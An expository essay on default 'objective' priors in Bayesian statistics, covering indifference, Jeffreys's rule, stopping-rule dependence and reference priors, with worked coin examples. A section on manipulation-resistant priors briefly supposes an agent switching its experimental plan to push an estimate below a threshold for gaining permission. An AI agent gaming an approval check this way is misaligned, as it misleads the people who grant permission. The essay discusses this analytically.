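# Objective priors in statistics and the choice of a default prior for learning agents

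## What a prior is and what a default would have to do

Bayesian statistics treats learning as revising probabilities. A learner's prior is the set of probabilities it assigns to hypotheses before it sees the data at hand. Bayes' theorem uses the data to update the prior into new probabilities, called the posterior, but it does not supply the prior. A default prior is a prior meant for use when no specific prior information is available. Statisticians call a default prior objective when a formal rule derives it from the statistical model or the problem rather than from anyone's opinion. They have looked for such rules for two centuries without settling on one. *Possibilistic inferential models* (2025), a recent review, finds no general consensus about which default priors, if any, are right.

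### Bayes' theorem and a coin

For a hypothesis H and data D, the theorem reads:

P(H | D) = P(D | H) × P(H) / P(D)

P(H) is the prior probability of the hypothesis. P(D | H), the likelihood, is the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true. P(D) is the average of the likelihood over all the hypotheses, weighted by the prior. Dividing by P(D) makes the posterior probabilities add up to one.

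Suppose a coin with an unknown chance θ of landing heads lands heads 7 times in 10 tosses. A model is a family of probability distributions for the data, usually indexed by one or more parameters. The model here has the single parameter θ, and the likelihood is 120 θ⁷(1 − θ)³, since 7 heads and 3 tails can occur in 120 orders. If the learner begins by treating all values of θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely, the average likelihood is 1/11 and the posterior density is 1,320 θ⁷(1 − θ)³. The posterior mean is 2/3, which is also the probability of heads on the next toss. The probability that the coin favours heads (θ > 1/2) is 0.89.

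A second learner has handled many ordinary coins and starts from a density proportional to θ⁴⁹(1 − θ)⁴⁹, which is concentrated near 1/2. After the same ten tosses, this learner puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 0.52 and the probability that the coin favours heads at 0.65. Both learners calculated correctly. The data enter the theorem only through the likelihood, which is the same for both, so the ten tosses cannot determine which learner is right.

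People routinely draw different conclusions from equally strong data because their prior probabilities differ from one claim to another. Goldstein (2006), in *Subjective Bayesian Analysis*, compares two experiments with the same result. Joan tastes ten cups of tea and says correctly for nine of them whether the milk or the tea went in first. Harry, who claims extrasensory perception, correctly forecasts nine coin flips out of ten. The likelihoods are identical, but Goldstein would be fairly convinced by Joan and unconvinced by Harry, because the two claims had very different prior probabilities.

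More data shrinks the disagreement. After 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, the two learners above would put the chance of heads at 0.70 and 0.68. In their survey *The Selection of Prior Distributions by Formal Rules* (1996), Kass and Wasserman say that the usual defaults give much the same answer when the sample is large, but they think it is dangerous to trust any default when the sample is small relative to the number of unknowns.

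That reassurance assumes that the data keep arriving whatever the learner believes, which may not be true for an agent, a learner that also acts. Suppose an agent earns a point for each head and may toss either this coin or another one. If its prior puts the other coin's chance of heads at 0.3, and it looks only one toss ahead, it will never toss the other coin, and it will go on believing 0.3 even if the truth is 0.9. Using the prior to decide which data to collect can also help greatly when the prior is good. Goldstein describes a software-testing project with the British telecoms company BT, in which the tests were chosen using the testers' prior beliefs about likely faults. Eight tests chosen this way were together more efficient than 233 that the original team had designed. A type of fault that the testers had thought almost impossible would presumably have attracted no test.

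### Equal probabilities for all possibilities

The oldest default is to give every possibility the same probability. Bayes did this in 1763 for a problem equivalent to the coin, and the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace made it general practice. The economist John Maynard Keynes named it the principle of indifference in 1921. As he stated it, several alternatives must get equal probabilities "if there is an absence of positive ground for assigning unequal ones" (quoted in Norton's *Problems for Probability*). He immediately added that the rule may lead to contradictions.

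A uniform prior is hard to fault when the list of possibilities is short and fixed. If we know only that exactly one of the gardener, the butler and the cook committed a murder, a probability of one third for each seems right. The uniform distribution is also the only one that stays the same however we shuffle the names, which is a mathematical reason to choose it.

The difficulty is in listing the possibilities. Kass and Wasserman repeat an example about life around the star Sirius. If the possibilities are "life" and "no life", life has probability 1/2. If they are "life", "planets but no life" and "no planets", it has probability 1/3. Kass and Wasserman say this is not so serious in practice, because scientists use their judgement to choose a level of detail that suits the problem. That is a fair defence of working statisticians, but it brings back the personal judgement that the rule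 was supposed to replace.

Giving equal probability to every item on a very fine list of possibilities can also prevent learning altogether. In *Simplicity and indifference*, Schwarz imagines a world with 1,000 ravens, of which we have seen 100, all black. If every possible pattern of black and white ravens had the same prior probability, then all 2⁹⁰⁰ patterns for the unseen ravens are still equally likely, and the chance that the next raven is black is exactly 1/2, as it was before we saw any. Similarly, if all sequences of heads and tails are equally probable, the chance of heads on the coin's next toss is 1/2 whatever the first ten tosses were, rather than the 2/3 we got from equal probabilities for all values of θ.

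A continuous quantity has no finest list of possibilities. The standard example comes from "Indifference", a chapter of the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's book *Laws and Symmetry* (1989). A factory makes cubes with sides between 0 and 2 cm, and we want the probability that the next cube has a side of at most 1 cm. If length is uniformly distributed, the probability is 1/2. But the cubes have volumes between 0 and 8 cubic centimetres, and a side of at most 1 cm means a volume of at most 1 cubic centimetre, so if volume is uniformly distributed, the probability is 1/8. If the area of a face is uniformly distributed, it is 1/4. A distribution that is flat in length is not flat in volume, because equal steps in length are unequal steps in volume, and the description of the factory gives no reason to prefer either scale.

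The principle is not invariant here, meaning that the beliefs it gives depend on how the unknown quantity is parameterised. One repair is to spread probability evenly over the logarithm, so that the range from 1 to 2 cm gets as much as the range from 2 to 4 cm. This works for cubes, provided the range excludes zero. For sides between 1 and 3 cm, the probability of a side of at most 2 cm is 0.631 whether we reason from length or from area. But the repair fails on a problem from the mathematician Richard von Mises, as van Fraassen credits the philosopher Peter Milne with showing. A glass holds 10 cc of wine and water, with at least 1 cc of each. The logarithmic rule gives a probability of 0.267 that at least 5 cc is water if we apply it to the share of water, and 0.5 if we apply it to the ratio of wine to water. The rule gives consistent answers under multiplication and powers, but converting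 a share to a ratio also requires addition or subtraction.

Another of the many problems of this kind is Bertrand's paradox about random chords of a circle, which Shackel's *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference* considers still unresolved. Norton's view is more radical, since he accepts that someone with no reason to prefer one possibility should treat them all alike, but denies that this has to mean assigning probabilities. Statisticians have mostly looked for a better rule instead. Jeffreys's rule, for example, gets its invariance from Fisher information, which measures how sharply the data can distinguish neighbouring parameter values.

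### Priors with infinite total weight

Another problem is that a constant density over an unbounded range, such as the whole number line, has an infinite total, so it is not a probability distribution. Statisticians call such a prior improper, and many default rules produce them. Using an improper prior in Bayes' theorem still often gives an ordinary posterior. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) states that this requires the likelihood multiplied by the prior to have a finite total over all parameter values. This condition always holds for a proper prior but must be checked for an improper one.

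Some rules recommend the prior 1/(θ(1 − θ)) for a coin's probability of heads, θ. Its total weight is infinite near 0 and near 1, so it gives a proper posterior only after the coin has shown both outcomes. After 7 heads and 3 tails, the posterior mean is 0.7, the observed frequency. After 10 heads and no tails, the total weight is still infinite and there is no proper posterior. The prior also gives no probability for the first toss, which is awkward for an agent that has to act before it has data.

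A common precaution is to cut off the parameter's range at some large bound, which makes the prior proper. Berger (2006), in *The case for objective Bayesian analysis*, warns that this can hide the problem without solving it. If the original prior has no proper posterior, the answer will often depend heavily on the bound, and bounds of K and 2K may lead to very different conclusions.

### The view that no rule is needed

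Subjectivists, an influential school, consider the search for a default prior unnecessary. For the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti and the American statistician Leonard Savage, a probability is a person's degree of belief. A person's beliefs must be coherent, which means roughly that nobody could construct a set of bets, at odds the person accepts, that guarantees the person a loss. Beyond that, people may start with any beliefs they like. A subjectivist needs no special justification for giving two hypotheses unequal probabilities, and so has no use for a formula that expresses ignorance.

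Goldstein defends this view on the grounds that it lets people see why they disagree. If two scientists differ about Harry, they can trace the difference to their prior probabilities for extrasensory perception or for sleight of hand. He thinks an automatic prior replaces the real question with an easier one, something like what a stranger who had just landed on this planet would conclude.

The practical objection to subjective priors is the effort they take. Berger recalls a study of vehicle fuel economy with roughly 3,000 parameters, for which his team trained engineers to state their beliefs as distributions. The engineers were statistically sophisticated, yet distributions from different experts almost never overlapped, and the team used default priors for the vast majority of the parameters. Kadane (2006), in *Is "Objective Bayesian Analysis" objective, Bayesian, or wise?*, points out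 that Berger still calls subjective analysis "indispensable", so objective and subjective Bayesians are closer than their labels suggest. The subjectivist advice to use one's own beliefs is incomplete for an artificial learner, because the learner has no beliefs until somebody supplies them, and following the advice therefore means using the designer's beliefs.

### Three readings of "objective"

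Defenders of default priors want different things from them. The most ambitious claim is that an objective prior is the uniquely rational belief. The British geophysicist Harold Jeffreys held in 1931 that a proposition has one and only one probability on given data, and that anyone who assigns another is "simply wrong". The examples of the cube factory and the glass of wine are direct evidence against this claim, at least if the unique belief is supposed to come from indifference. Berger, who favours default priors, considers a completely coherent objective method unattainable.

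Jeffreys later proposed that scientists settle on a prior by international agreement, as they had done with units of measurement. Kass and Wasserman report that by the 1990s most of the field had also moved towards treating priors as conventions. A convention cannot be false, and it stops individual analysts from choosing whichever prior gives the result they want. But the comparison with units is imperfect, because a length in inches converts exactly into centimetres, while two conventional priors can lead to conclusions from the same small sample that cannot be reconciled by any conversion.

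On the remaining reading, an objective prior is part of a procedure whose performance is guaranteed regardless of what anybody believes. In Berger's example, a psychiatrist wanted an interval for the probability that a patient with a positive test has the disease. Berger suggested a default prior and then simulated the procedure on many artificial data sets, each with three samples of 20. A 95% interval should miss the truth 2.5% of the time on each side. In one setting the default intervals missed 2.8% and 2.4% of the time, while a standard non-Bayesian method missed 0.04% on one side and 4.4% on the other. Goldstein objects that the answers from an objective analysis need not have any testable property. Berger's simulation did test one property, how often the intervals miss, and the default prior did well. But the simulated data came from the same model that the analysis assumed, so the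 guarantee holds only under that model. Draper (2006), in *Coherence and calibration*, takes the middle position that diffuse priors sometimes help to make stated probabilities match actual frequencies and sometimes do not.

### The tests for a default prior

A default rule for choosing a prior fails if two competent people can apply it to the same problem and get different priors. Having many rival rules is nearly as bad, and new ones still appear. *Bayesimax Theory* (2025) proposes priors that minimise information, whereas the older reference priors maximise what the data contribute. A default rule should also be invariant and computable, and it should perform well on small data, where the prior matters most. These requirements conflict, and *Properly constrained reference priors decay rates for efficient and robust posterior inference* (2024) concludes that no existing solution satisfies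 all the criteria at once.

A learner that other people depend on or compete with also needs a manipulation-resistant prior, meaning one whose results nobody can steer. Somebody might try to steer them in four ways.

A designer can choose a prior to get the result they want. Berger describes analysts who adjust a prior until the answer "looks nice", and notes that drug regulators prefer objective methods because most of the scientists with opinions about a new drug work for the company that makes it. A formal rule doesn't prevent this if the designer controls its inputs. In the cube factory, a designer who follows the rule of using a uniform prior can still choose which power of the length it applies to. A uniform prior on the k-th power gives small cubes a probability of 1/2ᵏ, which is about one in a thousand when k = 10 and 93% when k = 1/10. Rules that favour simple hypotheses have the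 same weakness because, as Schwarz remarks, a suitably contrived language can express any theory in a single letter.

If a learner's prior gives no probability to deceit, whoever supplies the evidence can steer its conclusions. Harry, for example, may succeed by mostly calling heads on a coin biased towards heads. Goldstein therefore gives an explicit probability to cheating or a flawed experiment, which a default prior on Harry's success rate alone would leave out. The supplier can also steer the learner without lying, by choosing which true results to pass on.

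Hypotheses that contain agents become a concern only when the prior is extremely broad. If the hypotheses are computer programs, some may simulate whole worlds with reasoning beings in them. Those beings might work out that a learner elsewhere is using their world to make predictions, and try to influence that learner.

Finally, the learner's choice of experiment can change the prior. Kass and Wasserman show this for a coin, where Jeffreys's rule gives one prior if the plan is to toss a fixed number of times and another if the plan is to toss until a head appears. If a learner runs both experiments and takes its prior from the first, its posterior from the same tosses will depend on the order of the experiments.

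## Jeffreys's rule

The principle of indifference failed on the cube factory because it gave no reason to spread probability evenly over length rather than volume. Jeffreys (1946), in *An invariant form for the prior probability in estimation problems*, took the scale from the statistical model. His rule spreads the prior evenly over differences that the data could detect, and the result does not depend on which parameter we use to describe the unknown quantity. Edmund Whittaker (1945), in his *Referee's report* for the Royal Society, was not greatly impressed, though he thought he knew too little about the subject to make a definite recommendation. Berger (2025), in *Counterexamples that helped to shape the objective Bayesian philosophy*, writes that the rule now produces the most commonly used prior in objective Bayesian analysis.

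### Fisher information and the rule

If f(x | θ) is the probability of data x under the value θ, the Fisher information about a single parameter is:

I(θ) = E[ −d²/dθ² log f(X | θ) ]

The second derivative is the curvature of the log-likelihood. Where the curvature is strong, a small change in θ makes the fit to the data noticeably worse. E is the average over all the data X that the experiment could produce if θ were the true value.

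For one toss of a coin, the log-likelihood is log θ after a head and log(1 − θ) after a tail. The curvatures are 1/θ² and 1/(1 − θ)². Weighted by their probabilities, θ and 1 − θ, they average 1/θ + 1/(1 − θ) = 1/(θ(1 − θ)). This is 4 for a fair coin and about 101 for a coin that lands heads once in a hundred tosses. In 1,000 tosses, a coin with a 0.01 chance of heads should give about 10 heads and one with a 0.02 chance about 20, with random variation of about 3 or 4, so the count will usually tell them apart. Chances of 0.50 and 0.51 should give about 500 and 510 heads, but the random variation is about 16, so the count won't reliably tell them apart. Information from independent observations adds up, so n tosses carry n times as much as one.

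The smallest difference that a given amount of data can detect near θ is proportional to 1/√I(θ). Imagine marking off the whole range of θ in steps of that size. The marks crowd together where the information is high, and their density is proportional to √I(θ). Giving every step the same prior probability yields Jeffreys's rule:

prior density ∝ √I(θ)

With several parameters, I(θ) is a matrix with an entry for each pair of them. The prior is then proportional to the square root of the matrix's determinant, which scales small volumes in parameter space as √I(θ) scales small lengths when there is only one parameter.

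The proof of invariance for one parameter is short. Suppose a second statistician describes the same model by γ, a smooth one-to-one function of θ. By the chain rule, the slope of the log-likelihood in γ is its slope in θ multiplied by dθ/dγ. In models smooth enough for the rule to apply, Fisher information also equals the average squared slope, so

I(γ) = I(θ) × (dθ/dγ)², and therefore √I(γ) = √I(θ) × |dθ/dγ|

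The factor |dθ/dγ| converts a probability density in θ into a density in γ, so the two statisticians give the same probability to the same set of possibilities. Jeffreys showed this for all transformations of any number of parameters, provided the model is differentiable in each of them.

For a coin that lands heads with probability θ, the rule gives a prior density proportional to 1/√(θ(1 − θ)). A learner who applies the rule to the odds, r = θ/(1 − θ), gets a density proportional to 1/(√r (1 + r)). Both densities give a probability of 0.205 that θ is at most 0.1.

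The rule cannot answer the original question about the cube factory, because it needs a model for some data and the question doesn't include one. Suppose we measure a cube's side with a ruler whose errors have the same spread at every size. The information about length is then constant, so the prior is uniform in length and the probability of a side of at most 1 cm is 1/2, even if we calculate in terms of volume. If we measure the volume instead, again with errors of constant spread, the prior is uniform in volume and the probability is 1/8. The answer under Jeffreys's rule therefore depends on what we measure, though not on which parameter we use.

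### The coin

Statisticians call the coin's prior Beta(1/2, 1/2), where Beta(a, b) is the distribution with density proportional to θᵃ⁻¹(1 − θ)ᵇ⁻¹. The uniform prior is Beta(1, 1). After s heads in n tosses, the posterior under Jeffreys's rule is Beta(s + 1/2, n − s + 1/2), and the probability of heads on the next toss is

(s + 1/2) / (n + 1)

Under Jeffreys's prior, the learner behaves as if it had already seen half a head and half a tail. Under the uniform prior, it behaves as if it had seen one of each, and after s heads in n tosses its forecast probability of another head is (s + 1)/(n + 2). The two forecasts are close after 7 heads in 10 tosses, at 0.682 under Jeffreys's prior and 0.667 under the uniform prior. After 10 heads in 10 tosses, they are 0.955 and 0.917. That difference matters more if a tail would do serious harm, because the risk of a tail is 1 in 22 under Jeffreys's prior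 and 1 in 12 under the uniform prior.

Ten tosses are too few to show which forecast is better. The main evidence for Jeffreys's prior is how it performs over repeated use. Welch and Peers proved in 1963 that, for a model with one parameter, one-sided intervals based on this prior contain the true value almost as often as stated. Kass and Wasserman report that the error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the sample size, while for other priors it generally shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n. Berger also gave the psychiatrist Jeffreys's prior, applied separately to three proportions. Work on minimum description length has shown that, for long sequences of data, the prior also comes close to the shortest possible code.

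### Where Jeffreys overruled the rule

Jeffreys's rule gives much worse results with several unknowns. Take a normal distribution with unknown mean μ and standard deviation σ. One observation carries information 1/σ² about μ and 2/σ² about σ. The determinant of the information matrix is 2/σ⁴, so the rule gives a prior proportional to 1/σ². Jeffreys found this unacceptable because, when several groups of observations have different means but share the same σ, each additional mean contributes another factor of 1/σ to the prior, which pushes the posterior towards small values of σ. Kass and Wasserman give an example with 30 observations in which, for a given sample mean and pooled variance, the learner is no less certain about one group's mean when it estimates ten means than when it estimates only one. It should be less certain, because estimating the other nine uses up some of the data.

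Berger describes a more extreme case, due to Neyman and Scott. Suppose we measure each of many objects twice with the same instrument to learn the variance of the instrument's errors. As the number of objects grows, the posterior from Jeffreys's rule concentrates on half the true variance, so more data makes the learner more confident of a wrong answer. The usual reassurance that priors stop mattering in large samples holds only if the number of unknowns does not grow with the data, and here it grows with each new object.

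Jeffreys solved this by judging μ and σ independent and applying the rule to each separately. The rule gives a uniform prior for μ when σ is fixed, and a prior proportional to 1/σ for σ when μ is fixed. Their product is proportional to 1/σ regardless of the number of means, and with this prior the posterior in the instrument problem converges to the true variance.

The repair gives up some of the invariance. Kass and Wasserman repeat an example from the statistician Peter McCullagh about the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails. If a quantity has a Cauchy distribution with center μ and scale σ, its reciprocal also has a Cauchy distribution. A statistician who records the quantity gets the prior 1/σ. One who records the reciprocal and applies the same repaired rule gets a prior that, translated back to μ and σ, is 1/(σ(μ² + σ²)). They have the same information and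 get different priors only because they recorded it differently. The unrepaired rule would give them both the same prior.

Jeffreys made other exceptions. He had earlier recommended a constant density for a parameter confined to an interval, which for a coin contradicts Beta(1/2, 1/2), and he used different priors again for testing hypotheses. Two people can therefore both follow Jeffreys and arrive at different priors. Ghosh (2011), in *Objective Priors*, finds that the general rule has many optimal properties when there are no nuisance parameters, which are unknowns that the model needs but the analyst is not trying to learn about. When there are nuisance parameters, many other priors are optimal, depending on the criterion. Berger calls the rule "great" for one parameter and "bad in higher dimensions".

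### Dependence on the planned experiment

Even for a single parameter, Jeffreys's rule can give different priors for the same model, unless the model is taken to include the experimenter's plan for when to stop. This is because Fisher information averages over all the results the experiment could produce, and these depend on that plan. Sun and Berger (2008), in *Objective Bayesian analysis under sequential experimentation*, use the general result that the information from an experiment with a stopping rule equals the information from one observation multiplied by the expected number of observations. With one parameter, the prior is therefore multiplied by the square root of that expected number, which usually varies with θ.

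If the plan is to stop at the third head, the expected number of tosses is 3/θ. A coin that rarely lands heads would keep the experimenter tossing for longer and so would yield more information, and the prior moves towards small values of θ. Suppose now that a coin lands tails nine times and then heads three times. The record of 3 heads in 12 tosses is compatible with at least three plans:

| Plan | Prior density, up to a constant | Posterior mean |
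|---|---|---|
| Toss 12 times | 1/√(θ(1 − θ)) | 0.269 |
| Stop at the third head | 1/(θ√(1 − θ)) | 0.24 |
| Stop at three heads in a row | √(1 − θ³)/(θ²(1 − θ)) | 0.18 |

A uniform prior gives 0.286 in every case. The probability of this exact sequence is θ³(1 − θ)⁹ under all three plans, so the whole difference comes from the prior.

This conflicts with the likelihood principle, according to which the likelihood for the observed data contains all the information about θ that an experiment provides. Two results with proportional likelihoods should then lead to the same conclusions. Bayes' theorem with a fixed prior always obeys the principle. Berger recounts how the statistician Allan Birnbaum derived it in 1962 from two assumptions central to the non-Bayesian statistics of the time. One is that a summary of the data can replace the data if it loses nothing relevant to θ. The other is that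 when an experiment is chosen at random, only the experiment actually performed matters. For example, an employee who is randomly given either an instrument with variance 1 or one with variance 3 should report the variance of the instrument used, not the average of 2.

Dennis Lindley, who attended Jeffreys's lectures in the 1940s, considered the dependence on the plan a plain mistake. Jeffreys regarded a coin's chance of landing heads as a real property of the world, and Lindley's *Comment on "Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited"* (2009) argues that ignorance of it should not depend on how somebody plans to study it. The error surprised him because Jeffreys had attacked standard significance tests for taking account of results that did not occur. Christian Robert and his colleagues, whose essay Lindley was discussing, accept the point in their *Rejoinder* (2009).

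### The objective Bayesian reply

Other statisticians see nothing to correct. Box and Tiao, who derived the different priors for the two coin experiments in 1973, found the disagreement "much less surprising than the claim that they ought to agree" (quoted in *Statistical reform and the replication crisis* (2018)). Their position makes sense if a default prior is meant to leave the conclusions to the data rather than express a belief about the coin. In *Rejoinder*, Berger (2006) describes it as a basic tenet of objective Bayesianism to separate prior opinions from the information in the data as far as possible. A prior with this aim must account for how much the planned data can reveal about each value of θ, which differs between experimental plans.

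Some numerical results support this. *Modification of Bayesian Updating where Continuous Parameters have Differing Relationships* (2013) compares the two priors when tossing a fixed number of times and when tossing until one outcome has occurred a fixed number of times. In each experiment, posterior probabilities matched long-run frequencies much better with that experiment's own Jeffreys prior than with the other's. The paper presents this as evidence against the likelihood principle. But a long-run frequency is an average over results that could have occurred and did not, so the comparison can persuade only people who already think such results matter, which excludes Lindley.

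Kass and Wasserman mention another possible defence, that the choice of experiment is itself informative. I think this defence is weaker than it first appears, at least for the coin.

Someone who plans to toss a coin until it has landed heads three times presumably expects heads to be reasonably common, but under Jeffreys's rule, that plan moves the prior towards coins that rarely land heads.

### An agent that plans its own experiments

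An agent normally decides what to do next after seeing each result, whereas a human experimenter can keep to a written plan. When the decision is whether to collect more data, statisticians call this optional stopping. In *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, De Heide and Grünwald (2017) argue that Bayesians can claim full immunity to it only if their priors match their beliefs closely enough that they would bet on them, although many statisticians regard Bayesian methods as immune. In their view, default priors are tools at least as much as beliefs, and should come with precise instructions about which inferences they support.

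To apply Jeffreys's rule exactly, an agent would need its complete policy in advance, including its reaction to every possible result, because the prior depends on the expected number of observations, which the policy determines. But a sensible agent chooses its policy using its posterior, which depends on the prior, and the rule does not resolve this circularity. Even for a fixed policy, the calculation takes a lot of computation. Where no formula exists for the expected number of observations, Sun and Berger describe a method that may simulate the entire experiment thousands of times for a single step.

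*Modification of Bayesian Updating where Continuous Parameters have Differing Relationships* computes one prior from all of an agent's experiments combined. The order of the experiments then doesn't matter, but merely planning another experiment can change the agent's beliefs. Suppose an agent has tossed a coin 12 times, a number fixed in advance, and has seen 3 heads. It estimates the chance of heads at 0.269. It now decides to continue until three more heads appear. If it recomputes the prior for the two experiments together, its estimate falls to 0.254 before it tosses the coin again.

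The prior can therefore be manipulated. If an agent needed an estimate below 0.25 to get permission for something, it could get one by adopting a different plan, and a designer could do the same by misreporting the plan afterwards. The scope for manipulation shrinks as data accumulate. With 30 heads in 120 tosses, the first two plans in the table give 0.252 and 0.249. A designer can also remove the problem by fixing Beta(1/2, 1/2) for every coin and every experiment. That restores the likelihood principle, though the fixed prior still causes problems in bandit tasks, where an agent chooses repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs. The prior is also then the designer's choice, since Jeffreys's rule would often have given a different prior.

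### From one correct probability to convention

Jeffreys came to think that such a decision was acceptable, provided that scientists made it together. Kass and Wasserman trace the change through successive editions of his books. He claimed in *Scientific Inference* (1931) that there was a single correct probability, and made a similar claim in the first edition of *Theory of Probability* (1939). In the 1948 edition he altered it, writing that "in a different world" the matter would be one for the International Research Council. In 1955 he allowed that there might be many equally good methods, and proposed the international agreement. He left the original claim out of the second edition of *Scientific Inference* in 1957. In 1963 he replied "but who needs a definition?" to Savage's objection that nobody had managed to define "know nothing" precisely.

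Jeffreys still believed in an initial state of ignorance and still applied the principle of indifference to a finite list of hypotheses. But his later view, that choosing a prior means choosing a convention, fits his practice better than his earlier view that a formula yields the only rational belief. He rejected 1/σ² because its consequences looked wrong, and only the later view gives him grounds for doing so.

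Kass and Wasserman suggest that a convention could be a catalogue of default priors for different models. Under Jeffreys's rule, the catalogue would need a separate entry for each experimental plan, or its users would have to agree to ignore the plan.

They consider Jeffreys's rule and its variants an acceptable standard, "the default among the defaults", when the data are plentiful relative to the number of unknowns. Several independent arguments lead to the rule, but many rely on approximations that hold only for large samples, so their warning about defaults and small samples applies to it too.

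The biggest open problem, in their view, is telling which situation one is in. Comparing the answers from two default priors may reveal more about the priors than about the data. The only completely reliable way to learn how much an informed prior would change the conclusion is to construct one and use it. An agent with only a default prior cannot make that check, and it has to make its first decisions when its sample is smallest.

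## Reference priors

Jeffreys's rule works well for one parameter, but Jeffreys had to make exceptions when there were several. In 1979 the statistician José Bernardo proposed the reference prior, which is the prior under which a learner would expect to learn the most from endless repetitions of the experiment. It usually agrees with Jeffreys's rule when there is one parameter, and it replaces his exceptions with a procedure when there are more. Bernardo (2005) argues in *Reference Analysis* that only this method meets all the usual requirements for an objective posterior, including invariance. The drawback is that the prior depends on which question the learner wants to answer.

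### Maximising the missing information

Suppose a learner with prior density π(θ) repeats an experiment r times and gets the results x₁, …, x_r. The amount it expects to learn is

J_r(π) = E[ log( π(θ | x₁, …, x_r) / π(θ) ) ]

J_r is the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, between the prior and the posterior, averaged over values of θ drawn from the prior and data drawn from the model. It is small if the learner starts out nearly certain, because the data can then change little. As r grows, the data come closer to revealing θ exactly, and J_r approaches what Bernardo calls the missing information, the gap between the prior and perfect knowledge. The reference prior maximizes this gap.

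With a finite list of hypotheses, the missing information equals the entropy of the prior, a measure of how spread out it is. Entropy is greatest when all the hypotheses are equally probable, so here the method agrees with the principle of indifference. A continuous parameter is harder, because knowing a real number exactly takes infinite information and J_r grows without limit. Bernardo therefore looks for the best prior at each r and takes the limit of those priors. Rearranging the formula gives

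J_r(π) = ∫ π(θ) log( h_r(θ) / π(θ) ) dθ, where h_r(θ) = exp( E[ log π(θ | x₁, …, x_r) ] )

The average inside h_r is over data generated by one fixed θ, so h_r(θ) is the typical height of the posterior at θ when θ is the true value. It is large where the experiment determines the parameter precisely. For a given h_r, the integral is largest when π is proportional to h_r.

This looks circular, since h_r contains the posterior and the posterior depends on the prior. But with enough data the starting prior stops mattering, so we can compute the posterior from almost any convenient prior π*. Berger, Bernardo and Sun (2009), in *The formal definition of reference priors*, proved under mild conditions that the reference prior is

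π(θ) = lim f_r(θ) / f_r(θ₀) as r → ∞

where f_r is h_r computed with π*, and θ₀ is any fixed value, which only sets the scale. In a regular one-parameter model, the posterior after many repetitions is close to a normal distribution with standard deviation 1/√(r I(θ)). The height of a normal curve is inversely proportional to its standard deviation, so f_r is proportional to √I(θ), which is Jeffreys's rule.

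The formula also works for some models where Jeffreys's rule does not apply. Suppose observations are uniformly distributed between 0 and an unknown maximum θ. Fisher information is undefined because the range of the data depends on θ, but the reference prior is 1/θ. If the largest of ten observations is 100, the 95% posterior interval for θ runs from 100 to about 135. Intervals constructed this way contain the true θ exactly 95% of the time.

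### The 2009 definition

Reference priors are often improper, and until 2009 their definition was partly informal for improper priors. The formal definition Berger and colleagues gave that year admits only "permissible" priors. A permissible prior must give a proper posterior for every possible data set, and the posteriors obtained by cutting the prior off at wider and wider bounds must approach that posterior, on average over the data. A reference prior is a permissible prior that has at least as much missing information as any other permissible prior when both are cut off at the same bounds.

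An example shows why the second condition matters. Let θ be a positive whole number, and let the observation x be θ/2 (rounded down), 2θ or 2θ + 1, each with probability 1/3. If x is 10, then θ must be 5, 20 or 21. A flat prior gives these equal probabilities, so the learner is two-thirds sure that θ is 20 or 21. But θ is one of the two larger values only when x came from halving θ, which happens one time in three. The flat prior always gives a proper posterior here, but the posteriors from cutting it off at larger and larger bounds do not, on average, get close to that posterior. With the prior 1/θ they do, and the probability that θ is 20 or 21 is about 0.33.

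### Stopping at finite data

A prior could instead be chosen to maximise what the learner expects to learn from the data it will actually get, which may seem more natural. For a single toss of a coin, this prior gives probability 1/2 to a coin that always lands heads and 1/2 to one that always lands tails, because one toss then shows which coin it is. For two tosses, it gives 15/34 to each of these coins, 2/17 to a fair coin, and nothing to any other. In *Objective Bayesian Inference and its Relationship to Frequentism*, Berger, Bernardo and Sun note that such priors are typically discrete even when the parameter is continuous, and that they change with the sample size, which they consider unappealing in practice.

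Mattingly and colleagues (2018), in *Maximizing the information learned from finite data selects a simple model*, defend priors that maximize the information expected from finite data, for scientific models with many parameters that the data barely constrain. In such models, the prior puts its weight on the edges of the parameter space, where the model reduces to one with fewer parameters. They argue that Jeffreys's prior, the limit of these priors for infinite data, can depend strongly on details that no available experiment could detect.

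That is a good argument for a scientist who will analyse one data set and wants the simplest adequate model, but it is much less attractive for an agent that keeps learning. An agent that planned for one toss and saw a head would be certain that the coin never lands tails. If it then tossed again and saw a tail, its posterior would be undefined.

### Why the prior depends on the question

Charles Stein showed in 1959 that a prior that works well for each of many unknowns separately can give poor estimates when they are combined. Suppose we measure k unknown means once each, with normal errors of variance 1, and want the sum of their squares. Under a flat prior, the posterior for a mean μ with measurement x is centered at x with variance 1, so the posterior expected value of μ² is x² + 1. But x² is itself too large by 1 on average, because it includes the variance of the measurement error.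 The learner's estimate is therefore too large on average by 2 for each squared mean, and by 2k for the sum.

If there are 100 means and each is 1, the true sum of their squares is 100, but the learner will expect about 300, with a standard deviation of about 32. Adding more means makes the learner more confident in a wrong answer. Berger, Bernardo and Sun point out in *Overall Objective Priors* (2015) that replacing the flat prior with a very wide normal distribution, a common precaution, gives virtually the same result.

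A flat prior on many means strongly favors large values of their sum of squares, s. With k means, the density of s is proportional to s^(k/2 − 1), so with 100 means, doubling s multiplies the density by 2⁴⁹, or about 560 trillion. The reference prior for s is proportional to 1/√s for any number of means, and with it the learner's estimate in this example is close to 100.

The new prior can also give bad estimates. Suppose one mean is 10 and the other 99 are zero, so that the sum of squares is again 100. A learner that used the reference prior for the sum, and gave equal weight to every direction in the space of means, would estimate the large mean at about 5, give or take 1. With the flat prior, its estimate would have been about 10.

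In Bernardo's procedure, the learner therefore starts by naming the quantity of interest. If there is one nuisance parameter, the learner finds the reference prior for it with the quantity of interest held fixed, then averages the likelihood over that prior. The quantity of interest is now the only unknown in the model, and the learner finds its reference prior. If there are more nuisance parameters, the learner removes them one at a time, starting with the least important. For a normal distribution, this gives 1/σ whether the quantity of interest is μ or σ. Jeffreys chose the same prior by judgement when his own rule gave 1/σ².

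The order of the nuisance parameters can change the joint prior, although in most problems it doesn't change the conclusions about the quantity of interest. When some of the priors are improper, the result can also depend on how the statistician bounds the parameters before taking limits. The procedure therefore gives a single result only after the statistician has chosen the model, the quantity of interest, the order of the parameters and sometimes the bounds.

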